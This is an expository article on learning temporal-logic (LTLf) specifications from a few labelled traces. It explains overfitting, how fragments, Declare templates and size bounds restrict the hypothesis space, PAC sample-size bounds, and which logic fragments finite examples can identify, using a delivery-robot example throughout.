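# Restricting specification grammars and templates to prevent overfitting

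## Why specifications learned from few examples overfit

A formal specification is a statement about a system, written in a language exact enough that each behaviour of the system makes it either true or false. Engineers need such statements to verify software, monitor machines while they run and set goals for planning programs. Writing them by hand takes training in logic and often goes wrong. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to generate them automatically back to the 1970s. In one approach, a person records a few example behaviours and marks each as acceptable or not, and a program searches for a specification that agrees with the marks.

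A few labelled behaviours are nearly always consistent with many specifications, most of which are not what the person intended. A learning program overfits when it returns a specification that fits the examples but misclassifies other behaviours. A common remedy is to restrict the specification language so that the program can return fewer incorrect specifications.

### Traces and temporal formulas

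*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Its owner wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. Two propositions, pickup and deliver, record what happens at each step. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, with the propositions that are true at each. Semicolons separate the steps, so "pickup; deliver" is a two-step trace. A step where neither proposition is true is written "wait".

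Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about traces, and LTLf is its version for finite ones. The rules are these, following De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*:

- A proposition holds at a step if it is true there. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) work as in ordinary logic.
- X φ ("next") holds at a step if another step follows and φ holds at that one.
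- φ U ψ ("until") holds at a step if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now until just before that one.
- F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ. It holds if φ holds now or later.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ. It holds if φ holds now and at every later step.

A formula is true of a trace if it holds at the first step. Two formulas are equivalent if they are true of the same traces. A learner succeeds if it finds any formula equivalent to the intended one.

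On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, so X true means that the trace has at least two steps. (Bathie and colleagues write X! for this operator and use plain X for a weaker one that is always true at the last step.) Some formulas that differ on infinite traces are equivalent on finite ones. For instance, De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G F φ and F G φ both mean that φ holds at the last step.

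The owner's wish is now easy to write down:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

The person has a target specification in mind, which the learner never sees. Under this specification, whenever a pickup occurs, no further pickup may occur from the next step on until a delivery comes.

### Two labelled traces, five formulas

The learner sees a sample consisting of a set P of accepted traces and a set N of rejected ones. Bathie and colleagues define the task as finding a formula of minimal size that is true of every trace in P and false of every trace in N. Size is the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree, roughly one for each proposition and operator. Researchers call this passive learning because the learner gets its sample once and cannot ask for more. The problem is NP-complete, even for some quite restricted parts of the logic.

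Suppose the robot's owner accepts "pickup; deliver" and rejects "pickup" alone. (Roy and Huang start from a slightly different pair, in which the rejected trace has both events in a single step.) The target fits these two labels. So do F deliver (a delivery happens at some point), X deliver (a delivery happens at the second step), X true (there is a second step) and G(pickup → F deliver) (no pickup goes without a delivery at the same step or later). On other traces the five come apart:

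| Formula | deliver | wait; wait | pickup; deliver; pickup | pickup; wait; deliver | pickup; pickup; deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F deliver | true | false | true | true | true |
| X deliver | false | false | true | false | false |
| X true | false | true | true | true | true |
| G(pickup → F deliver) | true | true | false | true | true |
| G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) | true | true | false | true | false |

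The formula X true has nothing to do with deliveries. It fits because the accepted trace happens to be longer than the rejected one. G(pickup → F deliver) is much closer to the target and differs from it on only one of these traces, "pickup; pickup; deliver". It accepts that trace because one delivery satisfies both pickups, which the owner does not want.

Preferring small formulas does not help here. F deliver, X deliver and X true have two nodes each, G(pickup → F deliver) has five and the target has seven, so a learner that returns a smallest fitting formula will always return a wrong one. It must also choose among several formulas of the same size. Neider and Gavran (2018) note in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that a sample can have several smallest formulas that are not equivalent, and their algorithm does not rank them.

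The same thing happens in experiments. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) gave their learner the task F(a ∧ F b), meaning that a happens and then b happens, at the same step or later. From a sample of 10, it returned a formula that required only that b eventually happen with high probability. With larger samples, the formula separately required a to happen eventually, but still didn't specify the order. On another task, G F a ∧ F b, the learner left out the part about a until the sample reached 50.

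### A formula that memorises the sample

The problem becomes trivial if the learner may return any formula of any size. For each pair of an accepted trace α and a rejected trace β, Neider and Gavran find the first step at which the two differ and write a formula φ(α,β) that describes the difference. The formula uses a row of X operators to reach that step, followed by whatever is true there in α and not in β. They join the formulas for each accepted trace with "and", then join the results with "or". The final formula is true for every accepted trace, because each makes its own part true, and false for every rejected trace, because every part contains a formula written to exclude it.

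To see what comes out, give the robot's learner two more labels. The owner accepts "pickup; wait; deliver" and rejects "pickup; pickup; deliver". There are now four pairs, and in all four the first difference is at the second step:

- "pickup; deliver" against "pickup" gives X deliver.
- "pickup; deliver" against "pickup; pickup; deliver" gives X deliver again.
- "pickup; wait; deliver" against "pickup" gives X true, since one trace has a second step and the other has none.
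- "pickup; wait; deliver" against "pickup; pickup; deliver" gives X ¬pickup.

The combined formula is (X deliver ∧ X deliver) ∨ (X true ∧ X ¬pickup), which simplifies to X deliver ∨ X ¬pickup. It classifies all four traces correctly but depends only on the second step. It is therefore true of "pickup; wait; wait", where the object is never delivered, and false of "wait; pickup; deliver", where the robot picks up and delivers the object one step late.

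The construction memorises the examples because its formula contains no G, F or U, so it can only list facts about numbered positions. More examples lengthen the list (a hundred accepted and a hundred rejected traces make ten thousand pairs) without turning it into a general rule. Neider and Gavran describe the result as overfitting and of little help in practice, but they use it to prove that a search through formulas of size 1, 2, 3 and so on must end, since some fitting formula always exists.

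The "or" must be the outer connective. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) puts it on the inside. On these four traces, that version simplifies to `X deliver`, which is false for the accepted trace "pickup; wait; deliver".

Requiring the smallest formula rules out the list, but the error remains because X ¬pickup alone fits all four traces. This formula has two nodes if a negated proposition counts as one node, and it too ignores everything after the second step.

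### When every example is an accepted one

Traces that a specification should reject can be hard to collect. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione et al., 2022) gives the example of a medical device, where collecting them could mean injuring patients. Without such traces, the smallest formula that fits the data is `true`, which holds for every trace and so gives no information about the system.

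One could ask for the opposite, a formula true of as few traces as possible. Then the answer is the exact list of the examples. Ielo, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning*, show how to write it: describe each step of each accepted trace in full, add a clause that marks where the trace ends, and join the descriptions with "or". For the single trace "pickup; deliver" this gives

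(pickup ∧ ¬deliver) ∧ X(deliver ∧ ¬pickup) ∧ ¬X X true

where the last clause means that there is no third step. A robot that waited for one step before delivering would violate this specification.

The useful formulas lie between these extremes, but accepted traces alone are not enough to determine which one is right. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no learner can be guaranteed to eventually settle on the right LTLf formula from accepted examples alone. To get a usable answer, they look for a formula that is true of few traces and stays within a fixed size limit.

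### Fragments, templates and bounds

All these failures occur because the hypothesis space, the set of specifications the learner is allowed to return, contains so many formulas that some wrong ones fit any sample. The version space is the subset that fits every example so far. There are three usual ways to make the hypothesis space smaller.

*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) defines a **fragment** as all formulas that can be built from the propositions with a chosen set of connectives. If the robot's learner may use only F and ∧, it can build F deliver and F(pickup ∧ F deliver), but not X deliver or X true. The formula p ∧ X p means that p is true at the first two steps. The paper shows that in the fragment with X and ∧, three labelled traces rule out every formula except this one and its equivalents. If the fragment also allows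 ∨, those traces no longer single out p ∧ X p, because (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too.

A **template** is a formula with blanks. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) defines it as an LTLf formula with free variables, which the user or the learner fills with events. The best-known collection is Declare, a language for describing business processes. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) lists its Response template as G(a → F b) and its Alternate Response template as G(a → X(¬a U b)). With pickup as a and deliver as b, Alternate Response becomes the owner's target.

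The effect on the robot is easy to work out by hand. Chiariello and colleagues tabulate ten templates with two blanks each. Fill the blanks with pickup and deliver, in both orders, and test the results against the first two labelled traces. Five survive:

- Responded Existence: if a pickup occurs anywhere in the trace, so does a delivery.
- Coexistence: both events occur or neither does.
- Response.
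- Alternate Response.
- Chain Response: a delivery comes at the very next step after each pickup.

The other two labeled traces leave only the target. The rejected "pickup; pickup; deliver" rules out Responded Existence, Coexistence and Response, and the accepted "pickup; wait; deliver" rules out Chain Response. An unrestricted learner, however, could explain the same four traces with X ¬pickup.

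This depends on the list being short. Declare also has an Alternate Succession template, which also requires each delivery to have its own earlier pickup, and it fits all four traces too. If the list included that template, the owner would have to label a fifth trace, such as "deliver" alone. The next section derives a general rule for how the number of examples needed grows with the number of candidates.

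A **bound** limits how large or how deeply nested a formula may be. Roy and Huang consider all formulas of size at most n and temporal depth at most d, where temporal depth is the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. The target has depth three, from G, X and U. Its size is seven for Roy and Huang, who count a negated proposition as one node, and eight for Ielo and colleagues, who count the negation separately. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, which also gives seven because pickup occurs twice but is counted once. A limit of seven can therefore allow the target in one tool and exclude it in another.

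A size limit makes the space of formulas finite but still large. With three propositions and a limit of eight, Roy and Huang's program generated up to 5.1 million formulas, and in a single run with a limit of nine it generated 31.4 million. A size limit also excludes only large formulas. It will exclude the memorising formula once the sample is large and varied enough, but the one for the robot's four traces has only five nodes, and X ¬pickup is even smaller. Templates excluded both formulas because neither matches a template on the list.

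### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

Fragments, templates and bounds are hard restrictions, so the learner can never return a formula outside the space they allow, whatever the examples. A soft preference leaves every formula available and changes only the order in which the learner tries them or the weight it gives them in advance. Both are forms of inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their agreement with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition.

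Restrictions and preferences are easy to confuse because the same idea can serve as either. A learner can restrict formula size by allowing no more than seven nodes, or prefer small formulas by trying them first. Roy and Huang's learner can take a hint from the user, such as that something required is missing, and use it either to try formulas of a certain shape first or to search only among those. Outside temporal logic, the textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* draws the same contrast between a learner that may return only conjunctions and one that builds decision trees. A decision tree can represent any Boolean function, so the second learner excludes no functions and only favours small trees.

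Examples can overrule a learner's preference for short formulas. If the robot's learner has settled on X ¬pickup because it is short, one accepted trace such as "wait; pickup; deliver" refutes it, and the search moves on to longer formulas, including the target. This is the advantage of what *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls soft inductive biases, which keep the hypothesis space flexible but steer the learner towards some solutions over others. The disadvantage is that the wrong formulas also remain in the space until someone supplies examples that rule them out.

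A hard restriction spares the user that work, but only if the space contains the target. The fragment with only F and ∧ does not, because adding steps to the end of a trace can never change such a formula from true to false, whereas the target is true of "pickup; deliver" and false of "pickup; deliver; pickup". Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) had already made the general point that an unsuitable language may make the intended concept impossible to describe, and therefore impossible to learn.

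## How many examples a smaller hypothesis space saves

A standard result in learning theory relates the size of a hypothesis space to the number of labelled examples that are enough to eliminate its bad hypotheses. This relation quantifies the advantage that a short list of templates gave the robot's learner.

### The bound for a finite space

Write H for the hypothesis space, |H| for the number of specifications in it and m for the number of labelled traces. The result needs five assumptions:

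- H is finite, and the user fixes it before seeing the examples.
- The traces are independent draws from one probability distribution, and the traces that matter later come from the same distribution.
- Every label is correct.
- H contains the target or a formula equivalent to it.
- The learner returns a member of the version space, so its answer fits every example.

The error of a specification is the probability that it disagrees with the target about a random trace. Call a specification bad if its error is greater than ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, bound the chance that a bad specification fits the whole sample:

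1. A single bad specification agrees with the label of one random trace with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. The traces are independent, so it agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H has at most |H| bad specifications. The probability that any of them fits the sample is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm).
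4. To keep this below some small δ, solve |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ for m:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every member of the version space has an error of at most ε, so the learner can pick any of them.

The number of examples required depends on the size of the space only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.05, doubling the number of candidates adds ln 2/0.05, or about 14 examples, however many candidates there were before. Halving ε doubles the total number of examples required.

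This guarantee limits the learned formula's error but doesn't ensure that the formula is equivalent to the correct one. If the robot makes a second pickup before delivering in only 3% of its traces, a formula that misjudges exactly those traces counts as good at ε = 0.05.

### Counting templates and formulas

Suppose a process has ten events and the learner may return one Response constraint, G(x → F y), where x and y are different events. There are 10 × 9 = 90 such constraints. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the user can be 95% sure that the error is at most 5% after (4.50 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 150, examples.

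For a general class of 3.9 million formulas, about as many as Roy and Huang's program generated on average for its largest targets, the bound rises to 364 examples. The template space is about 43,000 times smaller and saves 214 examples, which is a lot if a person has to label each trace, but less than one might expect from the ratio.

| The learner may return | Candidates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
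| one Response constraint over ten events | 90 | 150 |
| one Response or Alternate Response constraint | 180 | 164 |
| one constraint from ten two-blank templates | at most 900 | 196 |
| any conjunction of up to three Response constraints | 121,576 | 295 |
| one formula from the general class | 3.9 million | 364 |
| any conjunction of Response constraints | at most 2^90 | 1,308 |

In the last row, each of the 90 constraints is simple, but a learner that may join them freely makes 90 yes-or-no choices, and each doubles the space. There are fewer than 3.9 million conjunctions of up to four constraints, and 46.6 million of up to five. A list of templates is therefore a strong restriction only if there is also a limit on how many the learner may combine. By comparison, adding templates to the list increases the number of examples needed very little.

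The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (Karlin, 2017) put the same arithmetic in terms of description length. Fewer than 2^b rules have descriptions shorter than b bits, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule that fits m examples has an error of at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. The bound holds however the learner found the rule. A learner that merely prefers short formulas therefore gets the same guarantee as one restricted to them, provided it returns a short one. If it has to search longer formulas, the guarantee weakens as their length grows.

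### Why the counts are upper bounds

These figures count formulas, but only formulas that disagree on some trace need examples to separate them. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* gives a small example in which the learner predicts from six features of the weather and water whether someone will enjoy a water sport that day. The learner's language allows 5,120 expressions but only 973 different meanings, because all expressions with an impossible condition reject all days and so mean the same thing. At ε = 0.05, counting the duplicates adds 33 unnecessary examples to the bound.

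Many conjunctions of Response constraints are duplicates too. If b follows every a and c follows every b, then c follows every a, so adding that third constraint changes nothing. Merging all conjunctions that differ only in such implied constraints leaves at most about 9 trillion, the number of reflexive and transitive relations on ten elements. This lowers the bound from 1,308 to 657, still well above 364.

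The comparison with the general class also needs correcting because Roy and Huang's formulas used three propositions, while the templates use ten events. A formula within their limit of eight nodes mentions at most four propositions, so allowing ten would multiply the number of formulas by at most about 120. That would raise the requirement to about 460 examples, still fewer than the free conjunctions would need.

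The VC dimension, a measure that doesn't depend on counting formulas, suggests that the high figure for conjunctions is not just an artefact of a crude bound. A hypothesis space shatters a set of traces if, for every way of labelling them, some member of the space fits. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the space shatters, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to it. It can never exceed log₂|H|, so for the 90 single constraints it is at most 6.

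The VC dimension of free conjunctions is at least 25. If we split the ten events into five x's and five y's, we can write a trace for each of the 25 pairs in which that pair's x happens first and every y except that pair's own follows. This trace violates the Response constraint for its own pair and satisfies the other 24. A learner can therefore reject any subset of these traces and accept the rest by joining the constraints for the rejected traces' pairs, so labels for half of the traces give it no information about the other half.

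All of this assumes random traces. The robot's owner needed only a handful because each one distinguished between candidates that the others had not. If a learner can always find a trace that exactly half of the version space accepts, each label halves the version space. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* compares this to the game of twenty questions. Seven such traces would identify one target among 90, and 22 would identify one among 3.9 million. Free conjunctions could take up to 90 traces. Such traces don't always exist, and the learner needs more examples when they don't.

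### The error that more data cannot remove

So far H has contained the target. If it doesn't, the learner can do no better than the best hypothesis in H, whose error Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the approximation error. Any additional error in the learner's answer is the estimation error.

A learner in this position cannot insist on a perfect fit, so suppose it returns the specification with the fewest mistakes on the sample. For one fixed specification, the share of mistakes in the sample differs from the true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations. Summing over H as before and solving for m gives

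m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every specification's score on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. The winner may then look ε/2 better than it is while the best hypothesis looks ε/2 worse, so

error of the answer ≤ approximation error + ε

The learner needs far more examples when no specification in the class is perfect. The requirement rises from 150 examples to 6,551 for the 90 Response constraints, and from 364 to about 15,100 for the general class. When a perfect specification exists, one mistake is enough to rule out a bad one. Otherwise, the learner has to distinguish an error of, say, 10% from an error of 15%, which requires estimating both.

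More examples shrink ε but do not reduce the approximation error, which depends only on the language and on how often each kind of trace occurs. With more data, the learner is more likely to choose the best formula in the language, but that formula still gets some traces wrong.

Suppose the robot's learner has only the Response template, and the best formula it can build, G(pickup → F deliver), misjudges 10% of traces. More labelled examples cannot reduce that error. A learner using a general space of 3.9 million formulas that contains the target is guaranteed an error of at most 10% after 182 examples, and the guarantee improves with more. With fewer than 182 examples, the bounds cannot establish which space is better, because they are worst-case figures and either learner may do better in practice. With more than 182, the restriction can only hurt. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019),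 in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, proved no-free-lunch theorems for program grammars, so a better learning algorithm cannot avoid this trade-off.

### The robot with one template

The robot example shows how easily a user could miss this. If G(x → F y) is the only template, the two events give two candidates, G(pickup → F deliver) and G(deliver → F pickup). The owner accepts "pickup; deliver", which rules out G(deliver → F pickup) because no pickup follows the delivery. The owner then rejects "pickup", which also violates the remaining candidate, G(pickup → F deliver).

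After two labels, only one candidate remains. If H contained the target, this candidate would have to be correct. But it wrongly allows a second pickup before the delivery, and nothing in the learner's output shows the error.

Recording more accepted traces will never reveal the mistake. Every trace that satisfies the target also satisfies G(pickup → F deliver), since a delivery before the next pickup is still a delivery.

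Some learners ignore rejected traces by design. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes one, the FIND-S algorithm, which keeps the most specific hypothesis that covers the accepted examples. According to the chapter, ignoring rejected examples is justified if the labels are correct and the hypothesis space contains the target. The robot's traces don't meet that condition, so such a learner would keep G(pickup → F deliver) indefinitely.

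Whether accepted traces expose a mismatched template depends on whether it is too strict or too permissive. If the only template were Chain Response, G(x → X y), it would be too strict, and accepted traces would expose it. The trace "pickup; deliver" rules out G(deliver → X pickup), and "pickup; wait; deliver" rules out G(pickup → X deliver), which leaves no candidates.

With the Response template, the owner has to reject a trace that the surviving formula accepts, such as "pickup; pickup; deliver" or a single step in which both events happen. The formula accepts the single step because F counts the present step, which the target does not. Rejecting either trace empties the version space. Utgoff and Mitchell assume that the trainer has classified the examples correctly, so they treat an empty version space as proof that the language is inappropriate.

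The remedy is to add descriptions to the language. If the owner adds the Alternate Response template, G(x → X(¬x U y)), there are four candidates, and the same labels rule out all but the target. In the ten-event process, this second template would raise the bound from 150 examples to 164, which seems a small increase for protection against a target that the learner cannot express at all.

How the user extends the language also matters. Utgoff and Mitchell describe a program that learns when a method for solving integrals applies. The method worked on the integrals of cos⁵x and cos⁷x, but the program's language cannot describe both without including a rejected example. One repair is to add the term "exponent 5 or 7", which covers only those two examples. The other is to analyse why the method worked, which leads to the term "odd integer". The robot's owner could likewise add an exception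 to the Response constraint for the one rejected trace, but this would be a small version of the memorising formula from the previous section.

### Silent and visible failure

When the hypothesis space does not contain the target specification, the failure is detectable only if every candidate misclassifies at least one trace in the sample. The version space is then empty, so the learner returns nothing. If any candidate fits all the traces, the learner returns a wrong specification with no sign that it is wrong.

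A small space also lets users find out sooner when it is the wrong one. Karlin's proof of the bound for a finite space shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every specification with no mistakes on the sample has an error below ε. No step uses the assumption that H contains the target, which only ensures that some specification survives. So if every candidate has an error of at least ε, the same number of examples will empty the version space with probability at least 1 − δ, making the failure visible. At 5%, this guarantee takes 150 random labelled traces for the 90 Response constraints and 657 for their free conjunctions, even after merging duplicates.

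Silent failure is much more likely when the disagreements are rare. If the robot's surviving formula misjudges 10% of random traces, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including one it misjudges. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same chance requires about 1,500 traces.

Roy and Huang met this problem when testing wrong answers from a version of their learner that stops early. Their targets were expressible, but the difficulty of noticing a wrong formula is the same. Where any sequence of events could occur, 60 random traces exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In simulated environments such as a taxi and an office, where the random traces came from random actions, 60 traces exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed only 21. The formulas that escaped detection had an estimated error of at most 0.2%. That may be good enough for predicting ordinary behaviour, but the rare cases these formulas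 get wrong may include the dangerous sequence a user wants the specification to forbid.

*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* warns that a single misclassified example can also empty the version space, so the user has to work out whether the language or a label is at fault. Learners that tolerate a few mistakes avoid this problem, but they can hide a missing template. Given only the Response template and a 10% allowance for bad labels, such a learner could treat every double pickup as a labelling error and return the wrong formula without warning. The user's best clue would then be which traces the formula misclassifies. Random labelling errors should be scattered over all kinds of trace, whereas a missing template produces the same mistake repeatedly.

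## Temporal logic fragments that examples can identify

The sample sizes above assume random traces and a finite hypothesis space. Most fragments of temporal logic contain infinitely many formulas with different meanings, and even carefully chosen traces may never narrow them down to one. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) works out which fragments avoid this problem.

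### Sets of traces that leave one formula

A set of labelled traces uniquely characterises a formula within a fragment if the formula fits every label and every other formula in the fragment that fits them all is equivalent to it. Learning theorists call this a teaching set. Given such a set, any program that returns a fitting formula from the fragment must return the original formula or an equivalent one, whatever its method. A fragment is identifiable if every formula in it has a finite characterising set.

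In the fragment with X and ∧ over the propositions p and q, three traces are enough to identify p ∧ X p. The user accepts "p; p" and rejects "wait; p" and "p; wait". Every formula in this fragment requires certain propositions to be true at certain steps. The accepted trace rules out any requirement about q or a third step, which leaves p, X p and p ∧ X p. Rejecting "wait; p" removes X p, and rejecting "p; wait" removes p.

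If the fragment also has ∨, the user can rule out the rival (p ∧ X p) ∨ q by rejecting the trace "q", but no finite set of traces rules out every rival. The formula (p ∧ X p) ∨ Xⁿ p, where Xⁿ is n copies of X in a row, agrees with the target on every trace of n steps or fewer, because Xⁿ p is false there. If n is at least the length of the longest trace in the set, this rival fits the whole set.

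### The six identifiable fragments

Ten Cate and colleagues consider every combination of U, F, X, ∧, ∨, ¬, true and false, together with F̂, which is short for XF and means "at some strictly later step". For finite traces and three or more propositions, a fragment with at least one temporal operator is identifiable only if all its operators come from a single row of this table:

| Operators | What a formula can say | Example |
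|---|---|---|
| F̂, X, ∧, true | several events happen, in a given order or at given distances | F̂(pickup ∧ F̂ deliver) |
| F, ∨, true, false | at least one of several propositions is true now or eventually | F pickup ∨ deliver |
| F, ¬, true, false | one proposition is true (or false) now, at some step, at every step or at the last step | G ¬pickup |
| F, F̂, X, true | one proposition is true at a numbered step, or at some step from there on | X X F deliver |
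| X, ¬ | one proposition is true (or false) at a numbered step | X ¬pickup |
| F̂, ¬ | one proposition is true (or false) at some or every step from a numbered one on | ¬F̂ pickup |

Two of these fragments are identifiable simply because they contain few distinct formulas. With F and ∨, repeated F's collapse into one and F distributes over ∨, so each proposition p is absent, appears as p, or appears as Fp. Two propositions therefore give nine combinations, plus true. With F and ¬, each proposition gives eight formulas, so two propositions give 18 formulas, including true and false.

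The fragment with F̂, X and ∧ has infinitely many inequivalent formulas, but a single accepted trace reduces the candidates to finitely many. If the target has temporal depth n, the user accepts a trace of n + 1 steps in which every proposition is true at every step. Each X or F̂ moves at least one step forward, so any formula deeper than n refers to a step past the end of this trace and is false. Only finitely many inequivalent formulas of depth n or less remain, and each wrong one can be eliminated with one more trace. The examples therefore set the depth limit, which the user of a depth-bounded learner would have to guess in advance.

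In practice, a few traces may be enough. For example, three traces can identify the target F̂(p ∧ q). In these traces, "pq" is a step at which both p and q are true. Accepting "wait; pq" limits the depth to one and excludes any requirement on the first step. Accepting "wait; wait; pq" excludes requirements that use X to refer to the second step. Rejecting "wait; p; q" eliminates F̂ p, F̂ q and F̂ p ∧ F̂ q, leaving only the target.

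The depth argument comes from *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022), in which Fortin, Konev and colleagues studied formulas as database queries about events over time. They stated the result for a fragment that includes false, but ten Cate and colleagues point out that the proof works only without false. If the target is false, every example the user gives is a rejected trace, and Xⁿ p also rejects any finite set of traces once n is large enough.

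A finite characterising set can still be very large. Fortin and colleagues describe a target formula that uses F̂ and ∧ to join two sequences of events over four propositions. The sequences grow in proportion to n, but the user needs at least 2^(n+1) accepted traces to characterise their conjunction.

### Why so few fragments qualify

When examples fail to identify a target formula, it is nearly always because, as with Xⁿ p, an infinite sequence of other formulas agrees with the target on longer and longer traces.

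F and ∧ are enough to produce a series of rival formulas that no finite set of examples can fully eliminate. Let the target be F(p ∧ q), meaning that p and q are true at the same step at some point. Its rivals are F(p ∧ F q), F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F p)) and so on, with ever longer chains of alternating p and q. Since F counts the present step, one step with both p and q satisfies a chain of any length. Every trace that the target accepts thus satisfies all the rivals, so only a rejected trace could eliminate any of them. But p and q are never true together in a rejected trace, so each link of the chain needs a separate step. A chain with more links than the longest rejected trace has steps therefore fits every label.

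With F̂ in place of F, each link in a chain would need a later step than the link before it, so the short accepted traces would eliminate long chains. F̂ ignores the first step, but a user can get around that by adding a dummy step to the start of every trace.

Some formulas in the fragment with F, X and ∧ are identifiable even though the fragment as a whole is not. Fortin and colleagues give an exact test for whether a formula that describes a single chain of events is identifiable. After simplification, a formula fails only if some step after the first must satisfy two or more propositions and no X links that step to an adjacent one. F(p ∧ q) fails, but F(p ∧ X(p ∧ q)) passes, and four traces are enough to identify it among chain formulas. The user accepts "p; pq" and "wait; p; pq", and rejects "wait; wait; pq" and "wait; p; p; q; pq".

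Fragments that combine X or F̂ with ∨ are not identifiable, because no finite set of traces separates p from every formula p ∨ Xⁿ p, or from every formula p ∨ F̂ⁿ p. F is incompatible with ∧, and U is not identifiable even by itself. An identifiable fragment with a temporal operator must therefore omit ∧ or ∨. Either connective can be expressed using the other and ¬, so no fragment with a temporal operator and all the Boolean connectives is identifiable.

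U alone can express the requirement that r occurs and every step before it has p or q, as (p U q) U (p U r). One rival formula, p U (q U r), allows a run of p's and then a run of q's before r. Another, p U (q U (p U (q U r))), allows two such rounds, and further rivals allow more. Every rival is stricter than the target, so it rejects every trace the target rejects. A rival with enough rounds also accepts every accepted trace in the sample, because those traces have a limited number of steps.

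In their proof in the full version of the paper, ten Cate and colleagues instead use the target (p U q) U r. This does not work, because rejecting the trace "p; r" eliminates all these rivals at once, but replacing the last r with p U r repairs it. They also state the theorem for two propositions, but U alone can build only four inequivalent formulas from p and q (p, q, p U q and q U p), so examples can identify all of them.

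### Infinite traces and patterns

A single infinite trace can rule out infinitely many rival formulas. Rejecting the infinite trace "p; q; p; q; …" rules out every alternating chain, and accepting "wait; pq" is then enough to characterise F(p ∧ q), even in the fragment with F, ∧ and ∨. Infinite traces also make the fragment with X, ∧, ∨, true and false identifiable. The user takes each possible beginning of a trace, up to the target's depth, and extends it in two ways, once with nothing happening ever after and once with everything happening at every step. The user then labels both traces. A formula that fits these labels cannot depend on anything beyond that depth.

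A finite set of examples cannot identify every formula built from F and ∧, even when the examples can be infinite traces. Ten Cate and colleagues give the target F(p ∧ q ∧ F(r ∧ F(p ∧ q))), which the examples must distinguish from formulas that replace the first p ∧ q with a long alternation of p and q. Ruling out all of these alternatives would require a rejected trace in which p and q alternate forever and r comes afterward, but an ordinary infinite trace has no positions after an endless stretch.

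The paper therefore considers transfinite traces, which continue after infinitely many steps. A trace where p first holds after infinitely many steps satisfies F p but none of the formulas that require p within the first n steps. With such traces, the fragment with F, F̂, ∧, ∨, true and false becomes identifiable, although the construction can produce a set of examples doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Adding either ¬ or X makes the fragment unidentifiable again.

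Nobody can record a transfinite trace, but a user can write down a pattern that stands for infinitely many finite ones. Ten Cate and colleagues call these patterns schematic examples. A pattern lists conditions on successive steps, and the user may mark a condition or a fixed group of conditions as repeating any number of times, but may not put one repetition inside another. A formula fits an accepted pattern if it is true of every matching trace, and fits a rejected pattern if it is false of every matching trace. Two patterns characterise F(p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over p and q:

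- accepted: any steps, then a step with both p and q, then any steps
- rejected: any number of steps, none of which has both

Schematic examples can identify the same fragment as transfinite traces, so they allow "and" and "or" together on ordinary finite traces. But each label makes a claim about infinitely many traces, which is harder for a person to get right than a label for a single trace.

Patterns suit the delivery robot's rule fairly well, since two of them cover every trace that its owner would reject. One is a pickup, then any number of waits, then another pickup, with anything before and after. The other is a pickup followed only by waits until the trace ends. The accepted traces are harder to cover, but an LTL formula can make an exception for any single trace, so characterising the rule in full LTL would require patterns that cover all of them too. Accepted traces can mix one-step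 and two-step deliveries in any order, and a finite list of patterns without nested repetition cannot describe all the mixtures. Ten Cate and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that schematic examples cannot identify every formula of full LTL, and the robot's rule seems to be one that they cannot identify.

### Size bounds and preferences

Limiting formula size guarantees identifiability whatever operators the formulas contain, including U. Over a fixed set of propositions, only finitely many formulas have n nodes or fewer, so identifying the target takes at most one distinguishing trace for each other formula that is not equivalent to it. The same is true of a finite list of templates.

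Fortin and colleagues show how a limit on formula size affects the examples needed to identify F(p ∧ q). Among single chains of size at most n built with F and X, three traces characterise the formula. The user accepts "pq" and "wait; pq", and rejects a trace that repeats "p; q" n times. The rejected trace grows with the limit, so a learner with a limit of eight needs a rejected trace of 16 steps. By contrast, in the fragment with F̂, X and ∧, the examples needed depend only on the target formula.

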